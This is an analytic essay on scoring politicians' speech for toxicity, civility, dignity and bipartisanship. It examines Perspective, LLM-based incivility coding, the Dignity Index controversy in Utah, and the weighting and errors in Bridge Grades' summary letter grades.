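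Because of these differences, the score depends on whom the developer recruits. Suppose 80% of liberals and 50% of conservatives would find a post toxic. A two-thirds liberal pool of raters would produce a label of 0.7, and a two-thirds conservative pool would produce 0.6. Each label is accurate for its pool, but publishing only the average hides the disagreement among raters. Sap and colleagues also compared Perspective's scores with the ratings of different groups. On anti-Black posts, the scores tracked the ratings of people with more racist beliefs slightly better than other people's (0.29 against 0.17), but that difference could be due to chance. Jigsaw never documented who its raters were, so outsiders can't trace the source of the model's biases.

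Newer models repeat some of these errors. Sabadin and colleagues tested five open systems, including guard models released in 2025, in 11 languages. They used hateful statements without slurs or swearing, and harmless ones that resembled hate, such as texts that quoted abuse to condemn it. In English, the larger Qwen3Guard model flagged 26% of the harmless texts and missed 9% of the hateful ones. PolyGuard missed fewer than 1% of the hateful texts but flagged 61% of the harmless ones. The smaller Qwen3Guard model flagged about 65% of the replies that quoted or mentioned hate to oppose it.

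AUC is the probability that a model scores a random hateful text above a random harmless one. It doesn't depend on the choice of cut-off, and a coin flip would get 0.5. An older toxicity classifier got 0.52 in English and PolyGuard got 0.87, while individual human raters reached 0.99 on a comparable measure. In Arabic, and in Hindi written with Latin letters, none of the guard models got above 0.59. The study has limits. Guard models are built to screen requests to chatbots, and two of the three authors work for a company that sells safety software. The study also left out dialect and the most capable chat models, so it doesn't show whether a grader built on such a model would still penalise African American English.

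### Replacing the score with instructions

Researchers who study politicians increasingly write a definition of incivility and have a language model apply it. The largest example is Törnberg and Chueri's *Elite political incivility is rising across democracies* (2026). They analysed about 13.8 million tweets by members of parliament in 26 countries, from May 2017 to March 2022. GPT-4.1 scored each tweet from 0 to 3 based on its text, without the author's name, party or country.

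| Score | Meaning | What earns it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Civil | Criticism of policies or performance without insults or contempt |
| 1 | Mildly uncivil | Sarcasm, mockery or condescension; swearing for emphasis |
| 2 | Very uncivil | A direct attack on a person, party, institution or group, such as "liar" or "corrupt" |
| 3 | Extremely uncivil | Dehumanising language, threats, or calls to expel a whole group |

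These instructions deal with two of Perspective's failures. A politician who quotes abuse to condemn it should usually get 0, and one who calls for expelling a minority should get 3 even if the wording is polite. The insults to Senator Hale, "spineless crook" and "a senator whose vote is for sale", would each get 2.

The instructions also contain political judgments. "The policy failed" gets 0, but "The minister is incompetent" gets 2. The truth of an accusation makes no difference, as in Jacob and colleagues' definition of a personal attack, so calling someone a racist gets 2 whatever that person said. An attack on a government or a newspaper counts as much as an attack on an individual, and one bad phrase decides the score for the whole tweet. In unclear cases, the model must choose the lower score. An opposition politician could reasonably object that exposing incompetent ministers is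 her job. But she can read the rule and dispute it, whereas Perspective's critics had to guess what its raters had in mind.

Four people checked the model by coding 1,195 tweets without seeing its scores. The sample deliberately included many borderline cases. Weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more heavily, was 0.74 between the model and the coders, and 0.77 between two of the coders on a subset. Agreement between the model and the coders rose to 0.80 after an adjustment for the mix of ordinary tweets. The main analysis depends on the line between scores of 1 and 2. There, precision was 0.84 (the coders rejected about one in six of the model's "severe" labels) and recall was 0.65 (the model missed about a third of the tweets the coders considered severe).

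Törnberg and Chueri stress that the model was too lenient more often than too harsh, including towards the radical right, where it missed severe content in 13.5% of tweets. It was too harsh on 6.4% of radical-right tweets and 2.6% of social democrats' tweets. Those percentages represent about nine and eight tweets respectively, too few to establish a bias, but anyone who wanted to publish such scores by name would need a larger test.

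The share of tweets that scored 2 or 3 rose from about 2.7% in 2017 to 5.8% in 2021–2022. About 87% of the rise came from parties becoming harsher, and most of the rest came from harsh parties producing a larger share of the tweets. Nationalist and radical-right parties were the harshest throughout. The share of their tweets with these scores rose from 10.1% to a peak of 15.8% in mid-2020, then fell to 12.7%. It rose from 0.9% to 4.4% for conservatives and from 3.4% to 8.8% for the radical left. Parties in government had 38% lower odds of severe incivility than parties in opposition. Tweets about democracy and politics had about twice the average odds, and tweets about the economy had about two-thirds of the average. A grader with these rules would rate a member who mostly discusses taxes better than an equally polite colleague who mostly discusses election law.

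Perspective's scores confirmed that populist and opposition parties were harsher, but they showed no rise over time. Törnberg and Chueri blame the silent retraining and Perspective's weakness in smaller languages. Retraining would distort the trend only if they had collected the scores at different times, since a single run uses one model. The rise may also be missing because they used average toxicity, which can stay flat while a small share of extreme tweets doubles. They also found the rise with a second classifier, but they had trained it partly on GPT-4.1's labels. The rise is probably real, though the evidence for it comes mainly from labels by one model, given one set of instructions.

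### Fair uses of a toxicity score

Toxicity scores are most useful for deciding what a person should read first. A moderator with 10,000 comments can start with the highest scores, and a wrong score wastes a few seconds of her time. A civility grader could use the scores in the same way to choose passages for human raters, as long as it also sampled low-scoring passages to catch polite attacks.

Comparing average scores for large groups is reasonable if the model version, language and type of text are the same, but the size of the difference matters too. Singh, Mondal and Menczer (2026), in *F\*\*\* You Biden*, applied Perspective to more than 260,000 posts by X users about the 2024 American election. Republican-leaning posts were scored as more toxic than Democratic-leaning ones, and if there were no real difference, such a gap would appear by chance less than one time in a million. But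 the medians were close, at 0.144 for Republican-leaning posts and 0.129 for Democratic-leaning ones. A random Republican-leaning post would score higher than a random Democratic-leaning one only about 50.7% of the time, so the difference is useless for judging any particular Republican.

A publisher scoring a named politician's words can fairly print the passage, the score and the model version, and explain that the model predicts how many readers would find the passage rude. Relabelling the score as "civility" or "hate" would attribute to the raters a judgment they were not asked to make.

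## Civility and dignity ratings

A civility rating judges how a speaker treats the people she disagrees with, which is easy to confuse with how polite she is. A senator who calls a spending plan "a damned disgrace" is impolite, but most civility graders wouldn't penalize her because she attacked the plan and not its supporters. If another senator politely proposed taking the vote away from a religious minority, hardly anyone in that minority would feel that he had treated them civilly.

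In *Beyond Incivility* (2022), the communication scholar Patrícia Rossini distinguishes uncivil speech, such as swearing, name-calling and mockery, from intolerant speech, which attacks people's rights or equal standing because of the group they belong to. She applied the distinction to political comments on Facebook and news sites in Brazil. Uncivil comments often came from people who gave reasons and engaged with opponents. Intolerant comments were more likely in discussions about minorities among people who already agreed with each other. Rossini concludes that rudeness can be part of a healthy argument and that intolerance is the greater threat to democracy.

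Experts can find it hard to separate hate from other hostile content. *Manufactured divisiveness* (Ferrara, 2026) analysed hostile content from seven influence operations on social media and found that reporting all of it as hate would overstate the amount of hate about twofold. On the hardest cases, agreement between pairs of experts was only 0.37 to 0.50, measured by kappa.

Dignity differs from civility because, on most accounts, nobody can lose it. The philosopher Robert Fudge (2025), in *In defense of the Dignity Index*, explains that the Index's designers adopt the Christian view that every individual has inherent value. A politician who behaves badly still has dignity in this sense, and so does the opponent she insults. A dignity rating measures whether her words acknowledge this inherent value, so the highest marks require more than good manners.

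### What counts as a personal attack

America's Political Pulse identifies a narrow kind of incivility. Jacob and colleagues told GPT-4o to flag statements that question someone's character, honesty or patriotism; use insults or derogatory nicknames; attack a person's appearance, background or private life; allege corruption or malice without policy context; or aim inflammatory language at individuals instead of ideas. They told it not to flag criticism of policy and official acts, factual descriptions of someone's record, or general partisan criticism that targets no individual.

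An insult to a whole party still counts as an attack if it concerns its members' character, as in "Republicans are fascists" or "Democrats are communists." Such attacks can be hard to distinguish from ordinary partisan criticism. "Democrats have given up on the border" might describe the party's record or accuse its members of not caring, and the model has to classify it as one or the other.

Jacob and colleagues found that their method separated insults from policy criticism much better than Vader and TextBlob, two common older programs that score text as positive or negative. Both programs scored much ordinary policy criticism as negative and missed the hostility in many personal insults.

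The most contentious rule is that a statement can count as a personal attack even if it is true. "Senator X is antidemocratic" counts even if the senator tried to overturn an election. Jacob and colleagues would prefer the speaker to say that the senator's vote to reject certified results undermined democratic institutions. They argue that the public can check a specific accusation and hold the person to account for it. They also think that attacks on character degrade debate whatever their merit, and that politicians can use them when the facts are doubtful. The rule also has a practical advantage, because the model can classify two million statements without checking whether each one is true.

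Voters have good reason to care about character, because the person they elect will face decisions that nobody has foreseen. "Hale voted against flood relief" tells them about one vote, while "Hale can't be trusted" is a prediction about how Hale will act over the next six years. If that prediction is well founded, it may be the most useful thing an opponent can tell them.

Jacob and colleagues could reply that anyone with grounds for such a charge can state the grounds. This works well for bribery, because "Hale took money from a contractor" is more informative than "Hale is a crook". It works badly for lying, because "Hale's figures were wrong" leaves out that Hale knew they were wrong. A speaker who adds this has questioned Hale's honesty, which the model is instructed to flag. So if Hale lies about a colleague in neutral language and she calls him a liar, the model flags only the colleague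 for a personal attack.

Jacob and colleagues concede that questioning a legislator's integrity after criminal charges is relevant to fitness for office, but that their method may code it the same way as baseless abuse. Researchers who study rhetoric can accept this limitation, but it is a bigger problem on a public dashboard. In *America's Political Pulse Elected Official Data and Dashboard Launch* (2024), the Polarization Research Lab told citizens that they could use the data to see whether their representative was working for them "or harming democracy". The category is designed to ignore whether an accusation is true, so it can't support that conclusion about any particular legislator unless someone reads what she said.

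Jacob and colleagues write that the method also misses innuendo, coded language, memes, some sarcasm, and attacks on a politician's family or staff. They add that it doesn't systematically catch attacks based on race, ethnicity or appearance, which may fall mostly on women and minority legislators. In Rossini's terms, the Pulse measures incivility and could miss a good deal of intolerance, such as a polite proposal to disenfranchise a religious minority.

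### Testing the classifier

Because of these omissions, Jacob and colleagues call their count of attacks a lower bound. The count is a lower bound only if the model rarely flags harmless statements as attacks, and their test of the model leaves this uncertain.

Two coders with doctorates in political science independently labelled 500 statements, using the same instructions as GPT-4o. They agreed on whether a statement contained a personal attack in 92% of cases, and settled the rest by discussion. The model had 98% precision, 92% recall and 97% accuracy against their final labels.

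If precision and recall refer to attacks alone, these figures determine how many attacks the test contained. The model's mistakes are the attacks it missed plus the harmless statements it flagged, and together they make up 3% of the sample. Both can be written as fractions of the attacks:

share of attacks = (1 − accuracy) / [(1 − recall) + recall × (1/precision − 1)]

= 0.03 / [0.08 + 0.92 × 0.0204] ≈ 0.30

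The published figures imply that about 152 of the 500 statements (30%) were attacks. The model caught 140 of them, missed 12 and wrongly flagged about 3 of the 348 harmless statements. Because those figures are rounded, the share of attacks could be anywhere from 23% to 39%.

In the full collection of congressional speech, attacks made up a weekly average of 1.3% of statements. Jacob and colleagues describe the 500 statements as a random sample, but a simple random sample would have contained only six or seven attacks. The coders initially disagreed about roughly 40 statements, and each of those must have looked like an attack to one of them, so the sample probably had a higher share of hostile statements than the full collection. Oversampling attacks is often sensible, because seven are too few to measure recall well, but the resulting precision figure doesn't apply to the dashboard.

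If 1.3% of segments are attacks and the model makes mistakes at the same rates as in the test, 10,000 segments would contain 130 attacks, and the model would find 120 of them. It would also wrongly flag about 85 of the other 9,870 segments. Precision would be a little under 60%, so about two in five of the attacks listed on a legislator's profile would be mistakes. Precision could be even lower, because the 1.3% is the model's own count and includes its false alarms.

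Other evidence suggests that the model does better than this. In the quietest week it flagged only 0.2% of what Congress said, which would be impossible if it wrongly flagged 0.9% of harmless segments every week. It also found no attacks by 35 legislators in the two-year Congress. At a 0.9% error rate, a member with only 1,000 segments should have had eight or nine false flags. The harmless statements in the test were probably harder to classify than ordinary congressional statements. If the model's false alarm rate were 0.2% throughout, about 85% of its flags would be right.

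The estimate also changes if the published precision and recall are averages over attacks and non-attacks, which is a common way to report them. About 18% of the test examples would then have been attacks, and precision at a base rate of 1.3% would be roughly 80%, though that number depends on a single false alarm. The Lab could easily settle the question by having people check a few hundred randomly chosen flags.

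Until someone does that, the dashboard is much more informative about extreme legislators than about typical ones. A few members devote more than 20% of their posts or press releases to attacks, which no plausible error rate could explain. But 65% of members have rates above zero but below 1%, and classifier error could easily explain why one of them scores 0.3% and another 0.6%. The test also covered only GPT-4o and the 118th Congress, so a new model or a new style of insult would require another test.

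### The Dignity Index

The Dignity Index covers a wider range of speech than the Pulse's attack category, from threats of violence to generosity towards opponents. Ball and colleagues describe its eight levels:

| Level | How the speaker treats the other side |
|---|---|
| 8 | Treats everyone with dignity, no matter what |
| 7 | Engages fully, even on the deepest disagreements, and is willing to admit mistakes |
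| 6 | Looks for common ground and acts on it |
| 5 | Listens, and explains her own goals and views respectfully |
| 4 | Mocks or attacks their background, beliefs or commitment |
| 3 | Attacks their moral character |
| 2 | Accuses them of promoting evil |
| 1 | Calls for violence against them or approves of it |

The lower half of the scale measures hostility, while levels 6 and 7 also measure willingness to cooperate. Coders in the Utah pilot could give a 6 only if the passage contained explicit evidence of working with the other side, such as a bill co-sponsored with a member of the other party. A politician who respects her opponents but thinks it would be wrong to compromise on an issue will therefore usually get no more than 5. Many voters would admire her for refusing, so the difference between 5 and 6 partly reflects a political preference for compromise.

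Unlike the Pulse, the Index takes some account of accuracy. Ball and colleagues told coders to put a passage in the contemptuous half if it distorted an opponent's position to make that position less persuasive, so coders needed to know what the opponent really thought. They were also allowed to consider the parties of the speaker and her opponents, which gave them useful context but could let their own loyalties affect the scores.

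The University of Utah hired 22 students with varied political views from more than 95 applicants. Their agreement, measured by intraclass correlation, was 0.78 when they scored well-known historical passages and 0.75 when they moved on to Utah campaign material. It rose to 0.96 in a third round, in which they could change their scores after discussion. For the simpler choice between dignity and contempt, kappa was 0.82 in the first round, 0.74 in the second and 0.89 in the third.

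Ball and colleagues treat the final figure as a reason to trust the method. But people who discuss the same passages and then revise their scores can be expected to agree more, even if they started with quite different ideas of contempt. This seems to have happened to some extent. The spread of the students' scores shrank from between two and four points during early training to about one point, but the proportion who gave the score that the designers intended did not increase.

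The earlier figures are better evidence of a shared concept. A correlation of 0.75 on real campaign material, before the coders had discussed those passages, is respectable for students with different politics. But the students had already trained with the designers, and they had volunteered for a project about dignity. A more demanding test would be to give new coders the written guide and have them score new passages without discussion. Comparing their scores with those of people who had never seen the guide would show how much of the agreement came from the guide.

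Readers can't answer the question from the published scores either. The team reviewed the students' work and released passages whose scores matched the Index's intended meaning, so the public rarely saw cases where the students and designers disagreed.

UNITE's *Bipartisan National Citizens Panel Uses The Dignity Index To Score the Presidential Debate* (2024) describes a larger exercise, in which 80 people who broadly represented the American public scored passages from the 2024 campaign. In UNITE's *National Citizens Panel Concludes Its Work with Dignity Awards*, Tim Shriver, one of the Index's creators, said the panel had shown that people could recognise contempt from their own side. A panelist on the left wrote about coming to see flaws in the Democratic camp that had been hard to admit before. The announcement contains only such remarks and a list of prize-winning quotations, with no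 figures for agreement between left and right. It shows that some partisans found the exercise worthwhile, which is a more modest claim than Shriver's.

### Two difficult cases

In October 2022, Evan McMullin, an independent Senate candidate in Utah, accused the Republican incumbent, Mike Lee, of having "bowed down" to Donald Trump and of tireless efforts to reverse the result of a fair election for him. *Dignity Index rates campaign social media* (2022) gave the post a 3 and called it the most complicated message in the batch.

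The scorers said the Index allows very serious accusations and explained how McMullin could have earned a 5. He could have cited a text message Lee sent to the White House chief of staff on December 8, 2020, about a possible path if a few state legislatures appointed alternative slates of delegates. He could then have asked whether this was part of an effort to keep the president in power after he had lost.

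The revised version is better in that a reader can look up the message and judge it. "Bowed down" also adds an insult the accusation doesn't need. But the revision makes a smaller claim. McMullin said Lee had worked at this tirelessly, which one text message doesn't show. To support the original charge, he would have needed a series of messages and dates, which would not have fitted in a tweet. A low score for the wording is defensible, but a voter could easily take a 3 to mean the accusation was unfair, which the scorers never found.

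Martin Luther King's "Letter from Birmingham Jail" is a useful test because many people now admire it. King wrote it in April 1963 in reply to eight white clergymen who had called the city's civil rights demonstrations "unwise and untimely". Much of it would score well. King calls the clergymen "men of genuine good will" and says he wants to answer them patiently, which rates at least a 5. His statement that Birmingham had more unsolved bombings of Black homes and churches than any other American city is a severe charge, but it is factual and should not lower his score on either the Index or the Pulse.

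The passage on white moderates, by contrast, would probably count as a personal attack under the Pulse's instructions, because it criticises the motives of an identifiable group. King writes that he has almost concluded that white moderates are a greater obstacle to Black freedom than the Ku Klux Klan, and describes the white moderate as "more devoted to 'order' than to justice". On the Dignity Index, the passage would probably score 4, for attacking the other side's values and commitment, though a strict coder might give it a 3.

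One could rewrite the passage to describe only what moderates had done, such as asking Black Americans to wait, but this would remove King's explanation of why they had done it, which is the point of the passage. He was telling people who thought of themselves as allies that their priorities were wrong. Still, the example shows only that his score would depend heavily on which passage someone chose, not that the Index would condemn him.

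### The dispute in Utah

The Index was controversial from the start. The Bulwark's *Could the 'Dignity Index' Help Make Our Politics More Civil?* reports that some Utah voters accused its developers of secretly wanting to "neuter" conservatives, and that voters reacted more warmly to contemptuous speech from their own party. *The Dignity Index* (Renda and Johnson, 2025) makes the conservative case against the Index more fully. Renda and Johnson lead two Utah advocacy groups. One had attended an event about the Index and the other had talked to Shriver, and they thought he was sincere. But they objected that the Index confuses civility with truth and that institutions will use the scores to pressure people. They wrote that abolition, women's rights and the civil rights movement would all have scored poorly.

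The Utah Republican Party's *Resolution Defending Freedom of Speech and Condemning the Ranking of Speech* (January 2026) went further. It condemned as "an assault on liberty" any public or private system that scores speech for dignity, harm or social value. It also called for a ban on training in such systems by anyone who receives public funding. That demand fits poorly with the resolution's defense of free speech, since a ban would restrict what teachers and researchers may say about speech.

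Fudge said that Renda and Johnson, and an earlier resolution from Utah County Republicans, had misread the scale. Renda and Johnson had claimed that it measures how words make someone feel. Fudge correctly pointed out that the levels describe what the speaker does, such as mocking a belief or attacking someone's character, regardless of how the target feels. He also argued that nobody had called for censorship and that the Index rates words, not people.

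His other replies are weaker. He wrote that none of the critics had given a concrete example of a bad score, but the published scores from 2022 include a good candidate. Lee had posted that the government was doing things it was not intended to do, and that he was working to keep it from interfering with a medical company's "innovative industry". The scorers gave this a 4 because it encouraged contempt for the government without an argument. Lee had insulted nobody and had expressed a standard conservative view of regulation in a short post. A conservative who got a 4 for that could reasonably suspect the scorers found the view itself disrespectful.

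That doesn't establish a general bias against Lee. The same batch contained seven posts from each candidate, and three of McMullin's got a 3, compared with two of Lee's. One of McMullin's three claimed that Lee was Putin's "most reliable yes man" in the Senate. Individual scores could still be unfair even though the totals were similar.

There is also a philosophical disagreement about whether contempt is always wrong. Ethics Alarms' *What Do We Make Of “The Dignity Index”?* argued that contempt is sometimes appropriate and that expressing it can be a valid way to enforce social norms. It asked whether level 2 assumes that nobody is evil. Fudge says scholars of dignity universally accept that contemptuous, degrading speech violates it, but in *Hard Feelings* (2013) the philosopher Macalester Bell defends contempt itself as a fitting response to people who treat others as inferior. UNITE's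 scorers gave a practical defence, arguing that people who are treated with contempt dig in, whereas criticism of their actions may change them. That may well be true of the person being criticised, but politicians usually want to persuade the audience.

Some objections come from the other political side. In a letter to The Salt Lake Tribune (2024), a parent described an email from the school superintendent that announced new rules about questioning children's gender and asked families to adopt the Dignity Index. The parent thought the rules were degrading and resented being asked to respond to them with dignity.

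### Whether civility standards silence dissent

That parent's complaint is a version of an old argument that civility standards favour whoever is already in power, because powerful people have less need to accuse anyone. A government can defend its record, while its opponents have to explain what has gone wrong and who is responsible. The gap that Törnberg and Chueri found between governing and opposition parties supports this. In Jacob and colleagues' data, a third of all attacks were aimed at three people, the presidential candidates Joe Biden, Kamala Harris and Donald Trump.

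The next part of the argument is that these standards penalise harsh words and ignore harsh acts. A legislator who courteously announces a cut in flood relief isn't marked down, but a colleague who calls him heartless is. The political theorist Linda Zerilli, in "Against Civility" (2014), notes that women and other excluded groups have long been accused of incivility when they made political demands. She argues that treating incivility as a failure of individual manners distracts from the conditions that make people angry. The publisher of the ratings could reply that they are only meant to measure speech, and that voters can look up the legislator's votes elsewhere. This is a fair reply as long as the publisher doesn't present the ratings as a judgment of who is good for democracy.

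Another premise is that established institutions write the standards. Professors run the Pulse, and a national nonprofit developed the Index and tested it with a university. But it isn't always obvious which side is more powerful. Republicans dominate Utah's government, yet they see themselves as the targets of a standard written by academics and activists. The parent who wrote to the Tribune saw the Index as a tool of the school authorities. Both may be right, since the people who control the laws may not be the ones who set the rules of respectable speech.

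The last premise is that bad grades make people speak less freely. The publishers do want the grades to have consequences. Ball and colleagues say the pilot was meant to start a conversation that would "make contempt backfire". This is social pressure, far from censorship, and members of Congress have staff, money and large audiences to help them withstand it. A student or a junior employee has much less protection if a school or university adopts the same scale. The silencing argument is therefore stronger against using the Index in institutions than against publishing scores for senators. For the same reason, Renda and Johnson's worry about universities deserves more weight than their worry about politicians' courage.

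If all the premises are true, a standard applied evenly will still penalise challengers more, whatever their cause. Many of the radical-right parties that Törnberg and Chueri studied were in opposition too. Anyone who wants to excuse King's anger and penalise theirs has to judge whose cause is just, or at least whose accusations are true, and civility graders have tried to avoid both judgments.

In *Mere Civility* (2017), the political theorist Teresa Bejan argues that civility can be a minimal standard, one that demands little respect but lets people who despise each other's views go on living together and arguing. She draws on Roger Williams, the seventeenth-century founder of Rhode Island, who thought most of his neighbours' religious beliefs were damnable and told them so, but insisted that they had a right to live in the colony and worship as they chose. Bejan is wary of more demanding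 standards because people often use them to exclude opponents from the conversation.

A grader based on this idea would not flag King's criticism of white moderates, and probably not McMullin's post either. It would flag a politician who wanted to silence or expel her opponents, however politely she put it, which brings it close to Rossini's category of intolerance. Most of the silencing argument would not apply to it, but it would also miss the everyday insults that the Pulse and the Index were built to discourage.

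## Summary grades for contested judgments

Readers who see a passage next to its civility rating can decide whether they accept the standard behind it. That is much harder when a publisher combines many ratings into a summary grade. Suppose Senator Alder's three speeches each score 4 on the Dignity Index, while Senator Birch's score 1, 5 and 6. Both senators average 4. Alder mocked her opponents' beliefs in all three speeches. Birch was respectful in two and called for violence in the other. Many voters would consider that call disqualifying, but they couldn't tell from his average that he had made it.

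Other formulas rank the two senators differently. Birch has the higher median (middle score), 5 to Alder's 4. If each senator's worst speech decides the grade, Alder leads 4 to 1. Choosing a formula means deciding how far good behaviour can make up for bad, and the definitions of the eight levels don't settle that. An average also treats the step from 1 to 2 as equal to the step from 5 to 6, although the Index only puts the levels in order. If its designers had numbered the lowest level −5 instead of 1, the order would be the same, but Birch's average would drop to 2.

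News outlets in Utah averaged scores anyway to rank the 2022 candidates. Ball and colleagues objected mainly to the sampling, because the students had picked each candidate's best and worst moments. A candidate who speaks at level 5 throughout a debate, except for one 2 and one 7, would get the same published average (4.5) as a candidate who spends half the debate at 2 and half at 7. They thought an average might become possible once an AI tool could score everything a candidate said. That would distinguish these two candidates, but it wouldn't help with Alder and Birch, whose scores already cover everything they said. Ball and colleagues' other objection applies however good the tool is. They wanted people to talk about contempt, and thought ranking candidates would repeat the "divisive habit" of sorting people into good and bad.

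Combining different qualities raises a further problem, because someone has to decide how much each one counts. In this example, Senator Marlow is more accurate and Senator Finch is more civil:

| | Truth | Civility | Grade with equal weights | Grade with 60% truth, 40% civility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marlow | 90 | 50 | 70 | 74 |
| Finch | 60 | 85 | 72.5 | 70 |

Finch wins with equal weights, but Marlow wins if truth counts for more than about 54%. The senators' statements can't show whether truth should count for 50% or 60%.

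### Concepts without an agreed scoring rule

*Essentially Contested Concepts* (Gallie, 1956) gives a well-known account of why some disagreements of this kind never end. In Gallie's example, people who argue about whether a picture is painted in oils agree on what oil paint is, but people who argue about whether it is a work of art often disagree about what art is. Gallie thought that disputes about art, democracy and the Christian tradition were genuine, and that both sides could have good arguments and evidence even though no argument could settle them.

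He illustrated this with an imaginary championship in a game like skittles. One team bowls for speed, and others concentrate on direction, height or spin. The game has no points system and no official judges. Each team's supporters call it "the champions" because they believe it plays the game best, so the teams are competing over the criteria as well as the title. Introducing a summary grade is like adding a points system to this championship, because whoever designs it decides which style of bowling wins.

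Gallie set five conditions for an essentially contested concept. People must use it to credit someone with a valued achievement. The achievement must have several parts, although people value it as a whole. People must be able to rank the parts differently without absurdity. New circumstances must be able to change what counts as the achievement, in ways nobody can specify in advance. Finally, people who use the concept must know that others dispute their use of it, and must have some appreciation of their rivals' criteria.

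Gallie also considered the objection that the fans may be using one word for several different things, such as fast bowling and straight bowling, in which case they would have nothing to argue about once they noticed. He replied that the teams are playing for the same title if they all developed their styles by imitating a common exemplar, an earlier team or tradition whose play they admire.

The truth of a single claim doesn't meet these conditions, because people who disagree about whether Hale voted against flood relief agree on what would make the claim true. A politician's honesty over a whole career comes much closer. It includes accuracy, completeness, sincerity and willingness to correct mistakes, which voters can reasonably rank differently. Some would prefer a senator who gets figures wrong and apologises to one who always gets them right but leaves out whatever doesn't suit him.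 So people could dispute a truth score of 90 as a judgment of the politician even if nobody disputed any of the hundred verdicts it summarised.

Civility seems to meet all five conditions. Calling speech civil praises it, and civility combines tone, fairness and respect for other people's equal standing. Rossini and the designers of the Dignity Index rank those parts differently, and in the Utah dispute both sides used the word against each other. Martin Luther King may even be an exemplar, since admirers of civility standards and many of their critics both claim him, some for his patience with the eight clergymen and others for his refusal to wait. But some critics reject civility as a goal, so they are not part of the contest Gallie describes over what the concept properly means.

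One measure of bipartisanship is how many of a senator's bills had a cosponsor from the other party. People who dislike compromise will get the same count as people who admire it. They disagree about whether a high count is good, so the count alone fails Gallie's first condition. The concept becomes contested when a publisher uses the count to call a senator a "bridger" or to credit her with serving the country.

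### How Bridge Grades calculates a letter

Bridge Grades does both. Its methodology starts from six measures, converts each to a score by comparing a member with the rest of her chamber, and adds them up:

total = 3A + 2B + C + D + E + F

A is the number of bills she sponsored that attracted a cosponsor from the other party, and B is the number of cross-party bills she cosponsored. C and D are the number and share of her statements that were bipartisan. E and F are the number and share that were personal attacks, and higher values on these two lower the score. The last four measures come from America's Political Pulse, so measures based on an AI model's classification of her statements carry four-ninths of the weight. The methodology page lists the Pulse as a third-party data source and doesn't mention the model.

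Members can also earn bonuses. House members get one for belonging to the Problem Solvers Caucus, a cross-party group. Members of both chambers get one for representing a lopsided district or state, and another for being far from the political centre. The total then determines a letter grade. Members more than one standard deviation above the average get an A, and those more than one below it get an F. The median separates B from C.

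Bridge Grades has published the code with data from August 2025, which makes it possible to see what a letter can hide. Chrissy Houlahan is a Pennsylvania Democrat and Mark Messmer is an Indiana Republican who had entered the House that January:

| Measure | Weight | Houlahan | Messmer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsored bills with a cosponsor from the other party | 3 | 15 | 1 |
| Cross-party bills cosponsored | 2 | 73 | 6 |
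| Bipartisan statements | 1 | 60 | 2 |
| Share of statements that were bipartisan | 1 | 7.6% | 4.9% |
| Personal attacks | 1 | 64 | 0 |
| Share of statements that were personal attacks | 1 | about 8% | 0% |

Houlahan scores far higher than Messmer because of her bills, which is reasonable if collaboration means passing laws together. But the grades would mislead a voter who mainly wanted fewer insults, since the model flagged 64 of Houlahan's statements as attacks and none of Messmer's. The data imply that Messmer had made only 41 statements, compared with Houlahan's 786, so his lack of flagged attacks is weak evidence about his character. A letter grade doesn't show the sample size or distinguish bills from insults.

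The weights also limit how much errors by the Pulse's model affect the grades. A House member with 12 flagged attacks scores only about 10 points lower on measure E than a member with none, and total scores run to several hundred points. A dozen false alarms would rarely change a member's letter grade unless the member was near a cut-off. They could lower the score on measure F by more if the member had made few statements.

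The treatment of members who sponsored no cross-party bills matters more. The code gives them zero on measure A, and they include Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House. According to a comment in the code, congressional leaders probably don't sponsor many bills. Johnson therefore gets the same score as an ordinary member who introduced 20 bills and failed to interest anyone from the other party. In *The Model as One Rater Among Several*, Gara (2026) warns against entering a zero where a measure doesn't apply. Gara had language models place Middle Eastern parties on political scales, and left a cell blank if the question didn't apply to a party, because a zero would have put the party in the middle of a debate it wasn't part of.

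Because the grades are relative, half of each chamber gets a C or an F whatever its members do. If every member doubled her cross-party bills and halved her attacks, nobody's grade would change. An F means only that a member scored well below her colleagues, whereas on a school report it usually means the student hasn't learned the material. Grades from different Congresses aren't comparable either. According to Bridge Grades' *Methodology (for 118th Congress)*, the publisher updates its methods every term, and the previous version combined 12 metrics.

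The published code also appears to contain a mistake. To reverse the score for personal attacks, it subtracts the score from 1 instead of 100, so a House member with no attacks gets −27 rather than 72. Lowering everyone's total by 99 points would be harmless by itself, but two of the bonuses are percentages of the total, so members from lopsided districts got up to about six points less than intended. The effect is small, and outsiders can find it only because Bridge Grades published its code, which few graders do.

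### The argument against a single grade

The weights in any summary grade reflect political values, because they determine how much of one quality makes up for a lack of another. Citizens reasonably disagree about those values, so anyone who publishes a single grade takes a side, and misleads readers by presenting the grade as neutral.

Bridge Grades presents its grades as neutral. Its documentation calls the project "non-ideological" and claims that normalisation and fixed thresholds "eliminate subjective judgments", although it also describes the weights as configurable. Its sponsor, Mediators Foundation, writes of "impartial data" in *Bridge Grades debuts collaboration grades for 119th Congress*. Yet when new grades were released in December 2025, the project's director commended members with an A for "regularly putting country ahead of party" (Bridge Grades, 2025). A senator who thinks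 the other party's programme would ruin the country could reasonably reply that she puts the country first by opposing it.

Weights are less political when a score has a narrow purpose than when it is supposed to show who behaves well. The Center for Effective Lawmaking, an academic project, scores members of Congress on how far their bills get toward becoming law. A commemorative bill counts for 1, a substantive bill for 5 and a substantive and significant one for 10. Hardly anyone would say that naming a post office matters as much as reforming the tax code, so people of all parties can accept the order. The exact numbers are harder to defend, since nothing makes a significant bill worth two ordinary substantive ones rather than four. But the score only measures whether members get bills through Congress, not whether the bills are good.

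Not all disagreement among citizens is reasonable, and a grader doesn't have to accommodate someone who thinks that calling for violence is no worse than mockery. But people who agree that calling for violence is worse can still disagree about how many respectful speeches would make up for it, or whether any number could. The weights also don't affect who ranks higher when one politician does better than another on every measure. A publisher could avoid taking a side on the weights by reporting only those comparisons, but it would have to leave out pairs like Marlow and Finch, which are probably common.

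Defenders of summary grades can point out that voters need shortcuts, since nobody has time to read 786 statements by one representative. There is good evidence that shortcuts work. In "Shortcuts Versus Encyclopedias" (1994), the political scientist Arthur Lupia studied Californians who had voted on five complicated insurance measures. Those who knew little about the measures but knew which one the insurance industry supported voted much like well-informed voters. The shortcut worked because voters knew what the industry wanted, so those who distrusted it could vote the other way.

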